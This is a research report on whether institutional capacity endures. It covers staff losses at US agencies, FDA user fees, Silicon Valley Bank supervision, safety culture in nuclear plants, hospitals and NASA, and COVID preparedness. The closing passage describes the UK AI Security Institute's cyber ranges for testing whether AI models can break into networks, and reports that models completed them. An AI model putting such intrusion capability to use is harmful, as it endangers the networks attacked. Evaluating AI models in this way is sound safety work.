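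USDA now claims that most of the staff it has asked to move will do so, but employees dispute this, saying they lose nothing by accepting now and deciding later (Heckman 2026, *USDA employees dispute ‘inflated’ claim that most staff asked to relocate will do so*). The same thing happened in 2019, when the number of ERS employees who had accepted the move fell from 72 in mid-July (Government Executive 2019, *More than Half of USDA Science Agency Employees May Leave*) to 49 by 22 August, according to Baking Business. Broekema's warning about lessons drawn by an outside body seems to apply to USDA.

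### Money from the companies under review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had steadier funding than most regulators because drug companies pay for much of its work. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that reviews took too long, and the agency had too few reviewers to speed them up. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, most recently in 2022.

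GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that the number of staff mattered more than who paid for them. This suggests that the fees worked by paying for more staff, and that ordinary public money could have done the same if Congress had provided it reliably. Under the act, the FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level, so lawmakers can't simply replace public money with industry fees.

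The evidence on drug safety is mixed. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found no significant increase in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the data behind this result. The two findings are compatible, because hurried decisions near a deadline could be worse even if the average drug was as safe as before. If so, the deadlines are the problem, and a regulator could collect industry fees without them, although companies would then have less reason to support the arrangement.

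Fees also influenced where the FDA's expertise grew. At first the agency could spend them only on reviewing new drugs, which companies wanted to speed up. In 2002 Congress gave it limited permission to spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale, and broadened that permission in 2007. GAO found in 2002 that the FDA's other activities had received a shrinking share of its budget and that turnover among its scientists was high. FDA officials linked the turnover partly to the workload created by the review deadlines. So the fees paid for more drug reviewers but did not guarantee that experienced ones would stay.

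Industry fees now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal of the fee program. This gives companies influence over their regulator's pace and priorities. It also gives them a reason to defend its budget, because a company with a drug awaiting approval loses money if reviewers leave.

### Experts who saw the problem

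Secure funding does not ensure that a regulator acts on what its experts know. The Federal Reserve funds its operations from its own income, so it does not depend on annual votes in Congress. It supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

The next month the Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had identified weaknesses in how it managed the risks from interest rates and sudden withdrawals, but they underestimated how serious these were and did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

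One reason the review gives is that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%. Staff also described pressure in recent years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Silicon Valley Bank also tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a category with stricter rules and a different supervisory team. The new team needed time to get to know the bank and issued its first ratings more than a year later. Some of the soft information that the Dallas visitors lacked can evidently be lost even when one team hands over to another in the same organisation.

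The review should be read with some caution because the institution at fault conducted it. Michael Barr, who led it, wanted tougher rules, and blaming the lighter approach of earlier years supported his case. Still, the count of open findings is a matter of record, and an agency has little reason to exaggerate how many warnings it failed to enforce. Silicon Valley Bank was a different kind of failure from Dallas because the supervisors were present and had found many of the problems. Retaining more supervisors would not have been enough unless they were also willing and able to act sooner.

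### An agency that still exists in law

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. By the early 1990s the office had a budget of about $22 million a year and had become known for careful, expert studies. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending ended the office's funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it still legally exists but has no staff or money.

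The OTA's roughly 750 reports are still easy to find online. They record what its analysts concluded about the technology of their time, but assessing new technology still requires analysts. GAO began producing technology assessments on a trial basis in 2002 and did not establish a dedicated science and technology team until 2019, 24 years after the OTA closed. Congress had other advisers in the meantime, but it had to rebuild much of the specialised capacity.

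The OTA was vulnerable because Congress was both its only client and its only source of money. Critics complained that its studies arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and Congress could close it without angering an industry or a large group of voters. Drug companies, by contrast, would notice within months if the FDA lost its reviewers. The OTA's work may have been just as valuable to the public, but its beneficiaries were scattered and most had never heard of it.

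### Do experts leave when governments change?

The OTA lost all its staff at once after an election, but ordinary changes of government have smaller effects. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used the personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave at the start of a presidential term, especially from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. There was some evidence that officials just below them were less likely to leave at that time, possibly because departures at the top gave them a chance of promotion.

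Election dates are fixed in advance, so agencies' internal problems can't explain when these departures rise. Some of the timing may still reflect officials who delayed retirement until the end of a term. The records also count people rather than knowledge, so a senior official who trained a deputy before leaving looks the same in the data as one who left without a successor, even though the first takes less knowledge away.

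An agency can also keep its experts through a change of government but get somewhat less from those who disagree with the new leadership. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records with voter registrations for 1997 to 2019. They found that the partisan makeup of the civil service barely changed with the president's party. But contracts overran their budgets by about 8% more when the official in charge did not share the president's party. The researchers attribute this mainly to lower motivation.

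*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models officials who can choose whether to spend years acquiring expertise that has little value outside government. They do so only if they care about policy and expect to influence it. In this model, secure jobs keep officials in place but don't make them experts. This implies that a government that ignores its experts will eventually have fewer of them, even if nobody resigns.

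### The cuts of 2025

The records used by Bolton and colleagues end in 2011 and include nothing like the federal staff cuts of 2025. That year, the second Trump administration dismissed many recent hires, who had weaker job protection, and offered other employees incentives to resign or retire early. As a result, agencies lost some of their most experienced staff as well as newcomers who might have learned from them.

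In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs, though not those of its drug reviewers or inspectors. User fees may have helped protect the reviewers. But a review also depends on people who maintain records, run computer systems and handle legal questions, and losing them can slow the agency down even if every reviewer stays.

The losses are especially well documented at the 13 main federal statistical agencies, which do not regulate but need similar technical skills. Most lost between 20% and 30% of their staff between fiscal 2024 and December 2025, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025). The National Center for Education Statistics dismissed all but three employees. Six of the agencies lost at least a third of their staff between January 2025 and mid-2026, and hiring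 had barely begun to make up for it, according to Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*.

The Forest Service, which manages and studies national forests, lost permanent staff in 2025 at 2.5 times the average rate of the previous five years, and its hiring fell to a third of its earlier level. Casebolt reports that 46% of the employees who answered a survey thought the agency's services had worsened since 2024. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer, and the survey measured opinions rather than results.

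It is too early to know how long the damage will last. ERS recovered its headcount because USDA was willing to hire again and offered remote work. In 2026 many agencies are filling only a few posts, so they will probably recover less well than ERS did.

### Conditions under which expertise lasted

Agencies recovered better when enough experienced people remained to teach the newcomers. At the end of fiscal 2021 ERS had one employee with more than two years' service for every two newer ones, and NIFA had one for every four. The Dallas office had started again with two field supervisors for the whole district. A steady monthly retention rate does not capture this. Losing 4% of staff a month for a year removes about as many people as losing 39% in a single week, but the gradual loss gives departing staff time to train their successors.

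Written procedures helped most with repetitive work such as grant payments, and less when staff had to decide whether a property loan was sound or a bank's growth was dangerous. Evaluating an AI model involves both kinds of work. Running the tests is mostly routine, but interpreting a surprising result is closer to what the Dallas supervisors did.

Expert agencies got political protection from people who would soon suffer if the experts left. The FDA had the support of the drug industry, but in return the agency accepted deadlines and grew more dependent on fees. The OTA had hardly any such supporters. Statutes alone did not save the OTA's staff or ERS's research, although they did preserve the reports that ERS was required to publish.

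These conditions come from a few well-documented American cases. Only the Dallas study supports fairly confident conclusions about cause and effect, and it covers the harm from losing supervisors rather than how to keep them. The FDA's user fees, for instance, began when demand for new drugs was strong, and another regulator might not get the same result. Still, the evidence is good enough to show where most AI institutes are vulnerable. They have few experienced staff, no large sister agencies to borrow from, and budgets that depend on whichever ministers are in office. AI companies also have less reason than drug companies to defend their examiners, because they can usually release a model without an institute's approval.

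## Does a safety culture last once it is built?

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank found many of its problems but were slow to make the bank fix them. How people respond to a warning depends partly on their organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats risk. Where the culture is strong, a junior engineer who doubts a test result says so, and a manager delays a launch to check it. New employees copy their colleagues, so these habits could outlast the people who started them. They could also weaken so gradually that nobody notices until there is an accident.

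The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, an international group of experts concluded that written procedures were not enough and that plants also needed "the creation and maintenance of a nuclear safety culture". The word "maintenance" suggests they expected the culture to need continuing work.

### What a safety survey measures

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking staff, in a questionnaire, how they see their organisation's priorities. They call these perceptions the organisation's safety climate. Staff can be wrong about the priorities, or too polite to criticise them.

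*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of staff at 63 American nuclear power sites, 97% of those in operation, in the summer of 2010. The researchers received 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site. Staff rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers began with 110 statements, dropped 50 that were confusing, repetitive or a poor fit, and sorted the rest into nine themes, including managers' commitment to safety and a "questioning attitude" among staff. They checked that people at the same site gave similar answers, because an average of unrelated opinions would not describe a shared culture.

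Some survey questions are much less useful than others. Nearly everyone in the nuclear survey agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility (the average for that theme was 6.54 out of 7), so the answers barely distinguished good plants from bad ones. Other questions measure the wrong thing. For *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), experts compared 29 questionnaires with a standard definition of safety climate. Several included questions about how dangerous the job was, but offshore drilling is dangerous however careful the managers are. Answers to such questions were more closely related to past injuries than overall safety climate was, so including them exaggerates the importance of culture.

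Even a good questionnaire can't show cause and effect if researchers use it only once. Suppose a factory has few injuries and its staff say it takes safety seriously. The culture may have prevented injuries, or the staff may have inferred from the low injury rate that their managers were careful. Modern machinery could also explain both the low injury rate and the favourable answers. Injury counts may be unreliable too, since an American government audit suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. If a better culture makes people more willing to report injuries, the official count could rise as the workplace becomes safer.

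### Do surveys predict accidents, or reflect them?

Researchers can make some progress by looking at the order of events. Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies, separating those that counted injuries before the safety climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. Groups with more past injuries tended to have a worse safety climate (a correlation of −0.29 across 10 studies), and groups with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries later (−0.24 across 11 studies). Squaring these correlations shows that past injuries explain about 8% of the differences in climate between groups, and climate explains about 6% of the differences in later injuries.

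Safety climate scores therefore partly reflect recent accidents. They may fall after an accident even while managers are improving their procedures. A high score after a long period without accidents is weak evidence that a culture has lasted, because scores may rise during such periods even while people are becoming careless.

The link between safety climate and later injuries also varied widely, and in some workplaces it may have been close to zero. It was more consistent for one part of climate, which was whether staff believed that their managers were committed to safety. Stronger belief was consistently followed by fewer injuries, with an average correlation of −0.30. If that belief depends on particular managers, a change of leadership could damage a safety culture even if every other employee stays.

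Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin followed workgroups in a hospital for five years, measuring safety climate in the second and fourth years. Groups with a better climate later became more motivated to work safely, and more motivated people later reported safer behaviour. Where a group's behaviour improved, its accidents fell. The direct link between climate and accidents was erratic, although these results look like a causal chain. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* that climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth. Perhaps climate affects accidents too indirectly for a study of one hospital to detect the effect reliably.

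Bergman and colleagues had much more data. They surveyed 42 sites of a multinational chemical company in 12 countries, received 7,467 responses and linked them to more than 14,000 incidents over the two years before the survey and the two years after it. They allowed for other differences between sites, such as how dangerous the chemical process was, and then calculated how much the survey added to the prediction of later incidents:

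| Period after the survey | Differences in more serious incidents explained | Differences in minor damage explained |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| First 3 months | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| First 4 months | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| First year | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| First 2 years | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The researchers concluded that a survey no longer predicts the more serious incidents after three months, and recommended more frequent surveys. The safety culture itself probably lasted longer than that. The study's coefficients imply that a good score went with at least as large a reduction in minor damage in the second year as in the first, and this link should have weakened if the culture had disappeared by the spring. The three-month limit is also uncertain, because the more serious incidents were rarer and, with only 42 sites, a few of them could change the result.

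The sites also changed little relative to one another. Those with the most minor damage per employee in the year before the survey tended to have the most in the year after it, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this persistence may come from culture, but some may come from the chemical processes, which stayed much the same and generally predicted incidents better than the survey did.

The nuclear survey supports a similar conclusion over a shorter period. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the next (−0.27). Morrow and colleagues compared the overall score with 11 measures of performance in each of the two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In the second year, the score's link with human error weakened and its link with lost power production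 grew stronger. The researchers suggest that some problems build up before they affect a plant's official record. The score had no clear link with ordinary workplace accidents in either year, though accident rates are one of the most common measures of safety performance.

Because Morrow and colleagues surveyed the plants only once, they call their findings exploratory and say they can't establish cause. Together, the chemical and nuclear studies suggest that differences in safety culture last for at least a year or two. Neither followed the same culture for a decade, which is closer to the period that matters for early investment.

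### How the nuclear industry maintains its culture

American nuclear plants have had outside help with their safety culture for much longer than that. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. INPO rates the plants and shares the results with chief executives, but does not publish them. A poor rating hurts a plant's prestige and can raise its premiums, because the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets them.

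INPO also collects data between visits, including rates of human error and levels of chemical impurities in the plants' systems. These impurities rarely endanger anyone by themselves, but they may be a sign that staff are neglecting routine care. Managers can use such measures to track safety, since serious accidents are too rare to show whether it is getting better or worse.

*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, describes 20 years of consistent improvement and attributes it to the companies' own culture, INPO, a strong independent regulator and the regulator's greater focus on the most important risks. NEI has an obvious interest in saying so, and because all these influences were present at once, nobody can tell how much INPO contributed. Plants also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly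 stops earning money.

Even with repeated visits and a full-time regulator, a plant's culture could deteriorate badly. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Signs of the leak had been visible for years, but the company had put off a thorough inspection and kept the plant running. INPO had existed for more than 20 years by then. In 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which became one of the sources for the 2010 survey.

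Davis-Besse shows that outside checks don't guarantee a good safety culture, but the industry's response shows why a permanent body is useful. INPO could turn one plant's failure into guidance for all the others, and its teams could return every two years to check whether plants were following it.

### Michigan's success and England's copy

Intensive care offers a better test of whether a safety programme's effects last, because hospitals can count the infections the programme is supposed to prevent. Many intensive-care patients have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria on the line can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. Starting in 2004, a programme called Keystone asked more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan to follow five practices: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring a vein under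 the collarbone, and removing lines that were no longer needed.

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within a year and a half, and was 1.1 almost three years after the programme began. The later figure covers only 90 of the original 103 units, and those that dropped out may have done worse. The Michigan programme also had no comparison group at first, but later research suggests that much of the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that in a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

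England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with *Matching Michigan*, a programme that almost every intensive-care unit in the country joined. The average rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, a 60% drop that roughly matched Michigan's. From those two figures alone, the organisers could have declared the programme a success.

However, the units joined in four groups at different times, and infection rates fell just as fast in the units still waiting to join. Each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace as those caught inside. Hospitals throughout England were already improving, and *Matching Michigan* had no clear effect beyond that.

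Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. They found that the programme had transformed one of the 17, strengthened existing efforts in five and changed little in the other 11. Staff in those 11 units often thought they had already solved the problem. The government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and one of the few new recommendations was to wear a hat and mask.

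The English organisers had copied Michigan's list of practices more faithfully than the way its hospitals worked together. Michigan's units met every six months, often overnight, kept in contact by telephone and gradually took over the running of the workshops. English units went to two training events of a day or less, hardly met again, and ignored most of the online sessions. A university and the state's hospital association led the Michigan programme, while a government agency ran the English one, and some doctors suspected that it would use their infection figures to punish them. Few English units adopted the parts of the programme meant to change attitudes. Only three of the 17, for example, gave staff the safety survey.

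The unit that the programme transformed had tried to improve before and failed. When its staff began to count infections, they were shocked that the rate was much higher than they had believed. A young consultant then persuaded his senior colleagues to follow the new rules and had nurses watch them insert lines, with permission to interrupt mistakes. Junior doctors saw that the rules applied to everyone. Infections fell to zero. In another hospital, a junior doctor said that some consultants still made trainees insert lines wearing only gloves, because that was how the consultants did it themselves.

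An organisation that copies a successful programme can therefore get the checklist without the relationships that made people use it. But England's experience was not a failure of safety culture, because most of the units that gained little from *Matching Michigan* had already adopted the main practices through earlier campaigns, and infections were already falling. They also had less to gain than Michigan's units, where the initial infection rate was twice as high. Copying worked for the practices themselves, and the full programme seems to have helped most in units with a serious problem and a respected local leader determined to fix it.

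England's results suggest that an AI institute adopting another institute's published methods will still need its own leaders and its own reasons to believe the methods solve a problem it has.

### What accidents teach, and for how long

The transformed unit improved after learning that it was doing badly, and a study of rocket launches suggests that this is common. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined the worldwide record of orbital launches, where success and failure are usually easy to tell apart. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that lessons from failure faded more slowly, which corresponds to a higher retention rate in the forgetting model.

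A failed launch forces engineers to look for the cause and often to change the design, but after a successful one they have little reason to investigate, even if a part came close to breaking. An organisation with a good record may therefore learn slowly while people assume its experience is making it safer.

Lessons from failure still fade. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. After a serious error, the companies paid more attention to safety and made fewer errors. Over time, they shifted their attention to other goals, such as developing innovative drugs, and the lesson weakened until another serious error revived it. On this account, a company can forget even if nobody leaves, because managers who remember an accident can still give it less weight each year when they set priorities.

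The chemical company's records contain a hint of the same thing. Sites with a larger number of serious incidents in the month before the survey had a worse safety climate, and the incident counts explained about 6% of the differences in climate between sites. When Bergman and colleagues counted incidents over the previous seven months to a year, the relationship almost disappeared. But it returned when they counted over nearly two years, which simple forgetting can't explain.

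NASA is the best-documented case of an organisation repeating its mistakes. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, but managers came to treat it as acceptable because those flights had returned safely. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

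In February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch and made a hole. Foam had broken off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had again come to regard the problem as a maintenance issue because the shuttles kept coming back. Engineers asked for images of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

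The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and devoted a chapter of its report to the similarities with *Challenger*. In both cases, engineers with doubts had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Tight schedules added pressure both times.

NASA responded to the 1986 accident by redesigning the booster seals, stopping flights for more than two and a half years and creating a new safety office at its headquarters. The redesigned seals worked for the rest of the shuttle programme. The safety office lasted too, but the board found that it had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety work, which still depended on funding from the programmes it was supposed to check. NASA also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce during the 1990s. The agency kept what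 it had learned about the seals because engineers had built it into the hardware, much as the car plant kept its knowledge in its equipment, but it lost the more general lesson that a safe return does not prove a known defect harmless.

The shuttle flew 87 times between the two accidents without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence that the reforms had worked than it must have seemed. The chance of 87 safe flights in a row was about 42% if the true risk of disaster was 1% per flight, and still 17% if the risk was 2%. NASA's managers could not have told from the flight record alone whether the risk had doubled, but the foam damage was a warning sign.

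Learning from such small warnings is difficult. The chemical company encouraged staff to report events that might teach their colleagues something, and Bergman and colleagues found that sites with more reports had a worse safety climate. These sites may have had more problems to report. But a high number of reports could also mean that staff are alert, so overseers need to read the reports as well as count them.

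### Growth, upkeep or decay?

This evidence shows little sign that safety culture compounds. If it did, organisations that were already good should have gained the most from a new programme. In England, most of the units that had already improved gained little, partly because they had few infections left to prevent. The five that used *Matching Michigan* to strengthen their earlier work come closest to being an exception. They already had committed leaders and generally reliable data, which helped them use the programme. They improved steadily, but there is no evidence that their progress was speeding up.

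The evidence also suggests that safety culture doesn't inevitably decay. Michigan's infection rate stayed low for almost three years, and the chemical sites with a better safety climate still had less minor damage in the second year. The clearest relapses, at NASA and the drug companies, came when attention and money moved elsewhere. Safety culture seems to last as long as somebody maintains it, and the cases differ mainly in who maintained it and whether they had the authority to continue.

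*Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* provides a longer record of what maintenance can achieve, covering between 17 and 29 Israeli intensive-care units from 2011 to 2019. Central-line infections fell from 7.4 per 1,000 days of use in 2012 to 4.3 in 2013. They stayed between 3.5 and 3.9 from 2014 to 2017, then dropped to 2.2 in 2018, during the last phase of intensified prevention. Other bloodstream infections became slightly more common in 2013 and fell only a little in 2018, so a general improvement in hygiene probably doesn't explain either drop. The later drop is less certain, because the margin of error for the last phase just includes no additional effect. The steady rate from 2014 to 2017 suggests that the units' safety culture neither strengthened nor decayed on its own, and infections fell further only after a new effort.

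Researchers know much less about how to maintain a safety culture than about how to measure one. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) describes the causes of a good safety climate as "not well established". PNNL, an American national laboratory, reviewed the field for the nuclear regulator and likewise called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures. Regular visits by outsiders, visible commitment from senior managers and constant feedback on results appear in several of the successful cases, but nobody has tested them separately over many years.

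A safety culture is therefore a recurring expense for an AI company or institute. Starting three years early means paying for three more years of upkeep, and stopping the payments puts the earlier gains at risk. However, an early start also provides baseline figures, which are hard to obtain later. When *Matching Michigan* began, many English doctors were sure that their infection rates were already low, but the country had no national figures to check this against. Without earlier figures, nobody could tell which previous campaign had brought the rates down either. In 2011 England set up a permanent programme to create a national surveillance system, as *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes. An organisation that begins measuring early can later use its baseline to see whether its standards are slipping.

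## Does capacity built for one danger work on the next?

A hospital can count bloodstream infections the same way for twenty years because the danger hardly changes, but governments often face a different danger from the one they prepared for. How well they cope depends on the kind of capacity they built. General capacity helps against many dangers. It includes laboratories, analytic skill, the power to hire quickly and good working relationships with the people who hold important information. Specific capacity, such as a plan for one disease, a stockpile of one drug or a test for one ability of an AI model, helps mainly against one danger.

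Specific capacity is usually the better choice if a government knows which danger is coming. Suppose a unit of it is worth 1 if the expected danger arrives and *t* if a different one does, while a unit of general capacity is worth *v* in either case. If *p* is the probability of the expected danger, general capacity is the better investment when *v* > *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*. With *v* at 0.6 and *t* at zero, a government should choose specific capacity only if it is more than 60% sure which danger is coming. If specific capacity keeps a fifth of its value against other dangers (*t* = 0.2), the threshold drops to 50%. In practice governments need some of each, since a plan is useless without people to carry it out.

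### Did better-prepared countries have fewer COVID-19 deaths?

COVID-19 tested both kinds of capacity in almost every country at once. In October 2019, a few months before it spread, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries' preparedness from 0 to 100. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, but both soon had some of the highest death tolls in the world.

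Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their Covid-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more deaths. When the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, the score had no clear link with deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with a 10% higher death rate. The scores were also poor predictors of how soon a country found its first case, which depended mainly on how many travellers it received from China. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most other early studies also concluded that the index had failed its first real test.

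But the early figures were misleading. A country that tests few people misses many of its COVID-19 deaths, so being well prepared can raise the official count. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and the order in which the virus reached each country affected the early totals. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the UK for longer. The correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. Vaccines were available by then, and some of the change may reflect how quickly each country could distribute them.

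*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how much the method of counting matters. It compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, allowing for differences in income:

| Deaths counted | Death rate for each extra 10% on the index | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Adjusted for incomplete data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
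| Adjusted for incomplete data and age | 10% lower | 19.5% lower to no difference |

The final result is only just statistically significant. The link was stronger 100 days after the first case, when each extra 10% on the index was associated with a death rate about 16% lower. Preparation may have mattered most at the start, before less prepared countries had time to catch up.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this kind. It used age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. It covered 183 countries, according to PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand. Well-prepared countries generally had lower death rates, as the index's own website, GHS Index, reported. Some of the researchers work for NTI, which helps to produce the index, so they had an interest in this result.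 But the reasons for adjusting the data are sound, and Goldschmidt found a similar reversal.

A more serious objection is that the index may largely measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect. The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun.

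Jang and colleagues found that only two of the index's six parts had a clear link with lower mortality in 2021: early detection of outbreaks and the "risk environment", which covers matters such as political stability and infrastructure. The part that scores plans and exercises for responding to an outbreak had no clear link. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) had similarly reported in *The Lancet* that preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates across 177 countries, but that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

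The adjusted studies make it likely that preparation saved lives, though they can't cleanly separate its effect from that of being a rich, well-run country. General capacity has the better record in these comparisons, but it includes political stability and public trust, which a health ministry can't build.

### What South Korea and Britain had built

MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, reached South Korea in 2015, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government was slow to trace contacts and at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading. Afterwards it hired more outbreak investigators, raised the status of its disease control agency and strengthened its legal power to trace infected people's movements through phone and payment records. It also created a fast procedure for approving new diagnostic tests in an emergency.

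The approval procedure could be used for any new disease, whereas a stockpile of MERS tests would have been useless against COVID-19. In late January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop tests for the new virus, and they approved the first one about a week later. South Korea recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, while the UK, with a population about 30% larger, recorded more than 70,000.

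Two countries are too few to prove that the reforms made the difference. South Korea's only land border is closed, which makes it easier to screen travellers, and its people were already used to wearing masks. The two diseases are also close relatives, so the capacity built for the first did not have to change much to work on the second.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examines how Britain planned for emergencies before 2020. It concluded that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic" and planned solely for influenza, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The government wrote its pandemic plan in 2011, and two successive health secretaries failed to update it. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports the inquiry's view that this left Britain relying too much on vaccines and antiviral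 drugs that had no effect on the new virus.

Planners couldn't have known which virus would come next, so guessing wrong was forgivable. Their greater mistake was to assume that a new influenza virus would spread whatever they did, which led them not to build a system for large-scale testing and tracing. They had a chance to notice this mistake in 2016, when health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. The officials agreed, among other actions, to write a briefing on South Korea's experience, but the exercise had little effect on national plans.

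Britain had general capacity, but in 2019 the government moved officials from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Work on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza rehearsal, was already two years late and fell further behind. Skilled generalists are useful because a government can move them to whatever is most urgent, but that also makes them easy to take away from a danger that has not arrived yet.

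The Brexit work had some value in the pandemic too. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that Britain came within hours of running out of some intensive-care medicines, and that information gathered for a no-deal Brexit helped prevent it. Hancock was defending his own record, but the claim is plausible because knowing where medicines come from is useful in any shortage.

British medical research transferred better than the pandemic plan did. Scientists in Oxford had been testing a MERS vaccine that used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions for one of the MERS virus's proteins. In early 2020 they replaced those instructions with ones for a protein from the new coronavirus and kept the carrier. Regulators approved the vaccine that December. Although the earlier work was specific to MERS, the team could change one part of the vaccine and reuse the rest.

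### How quickly AI tests go out of date

AI overseers face a new version of this problem every few months. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can break in. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on seven models it had tested on two ranges, and no model had yet completed either. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon completed the other range as well.

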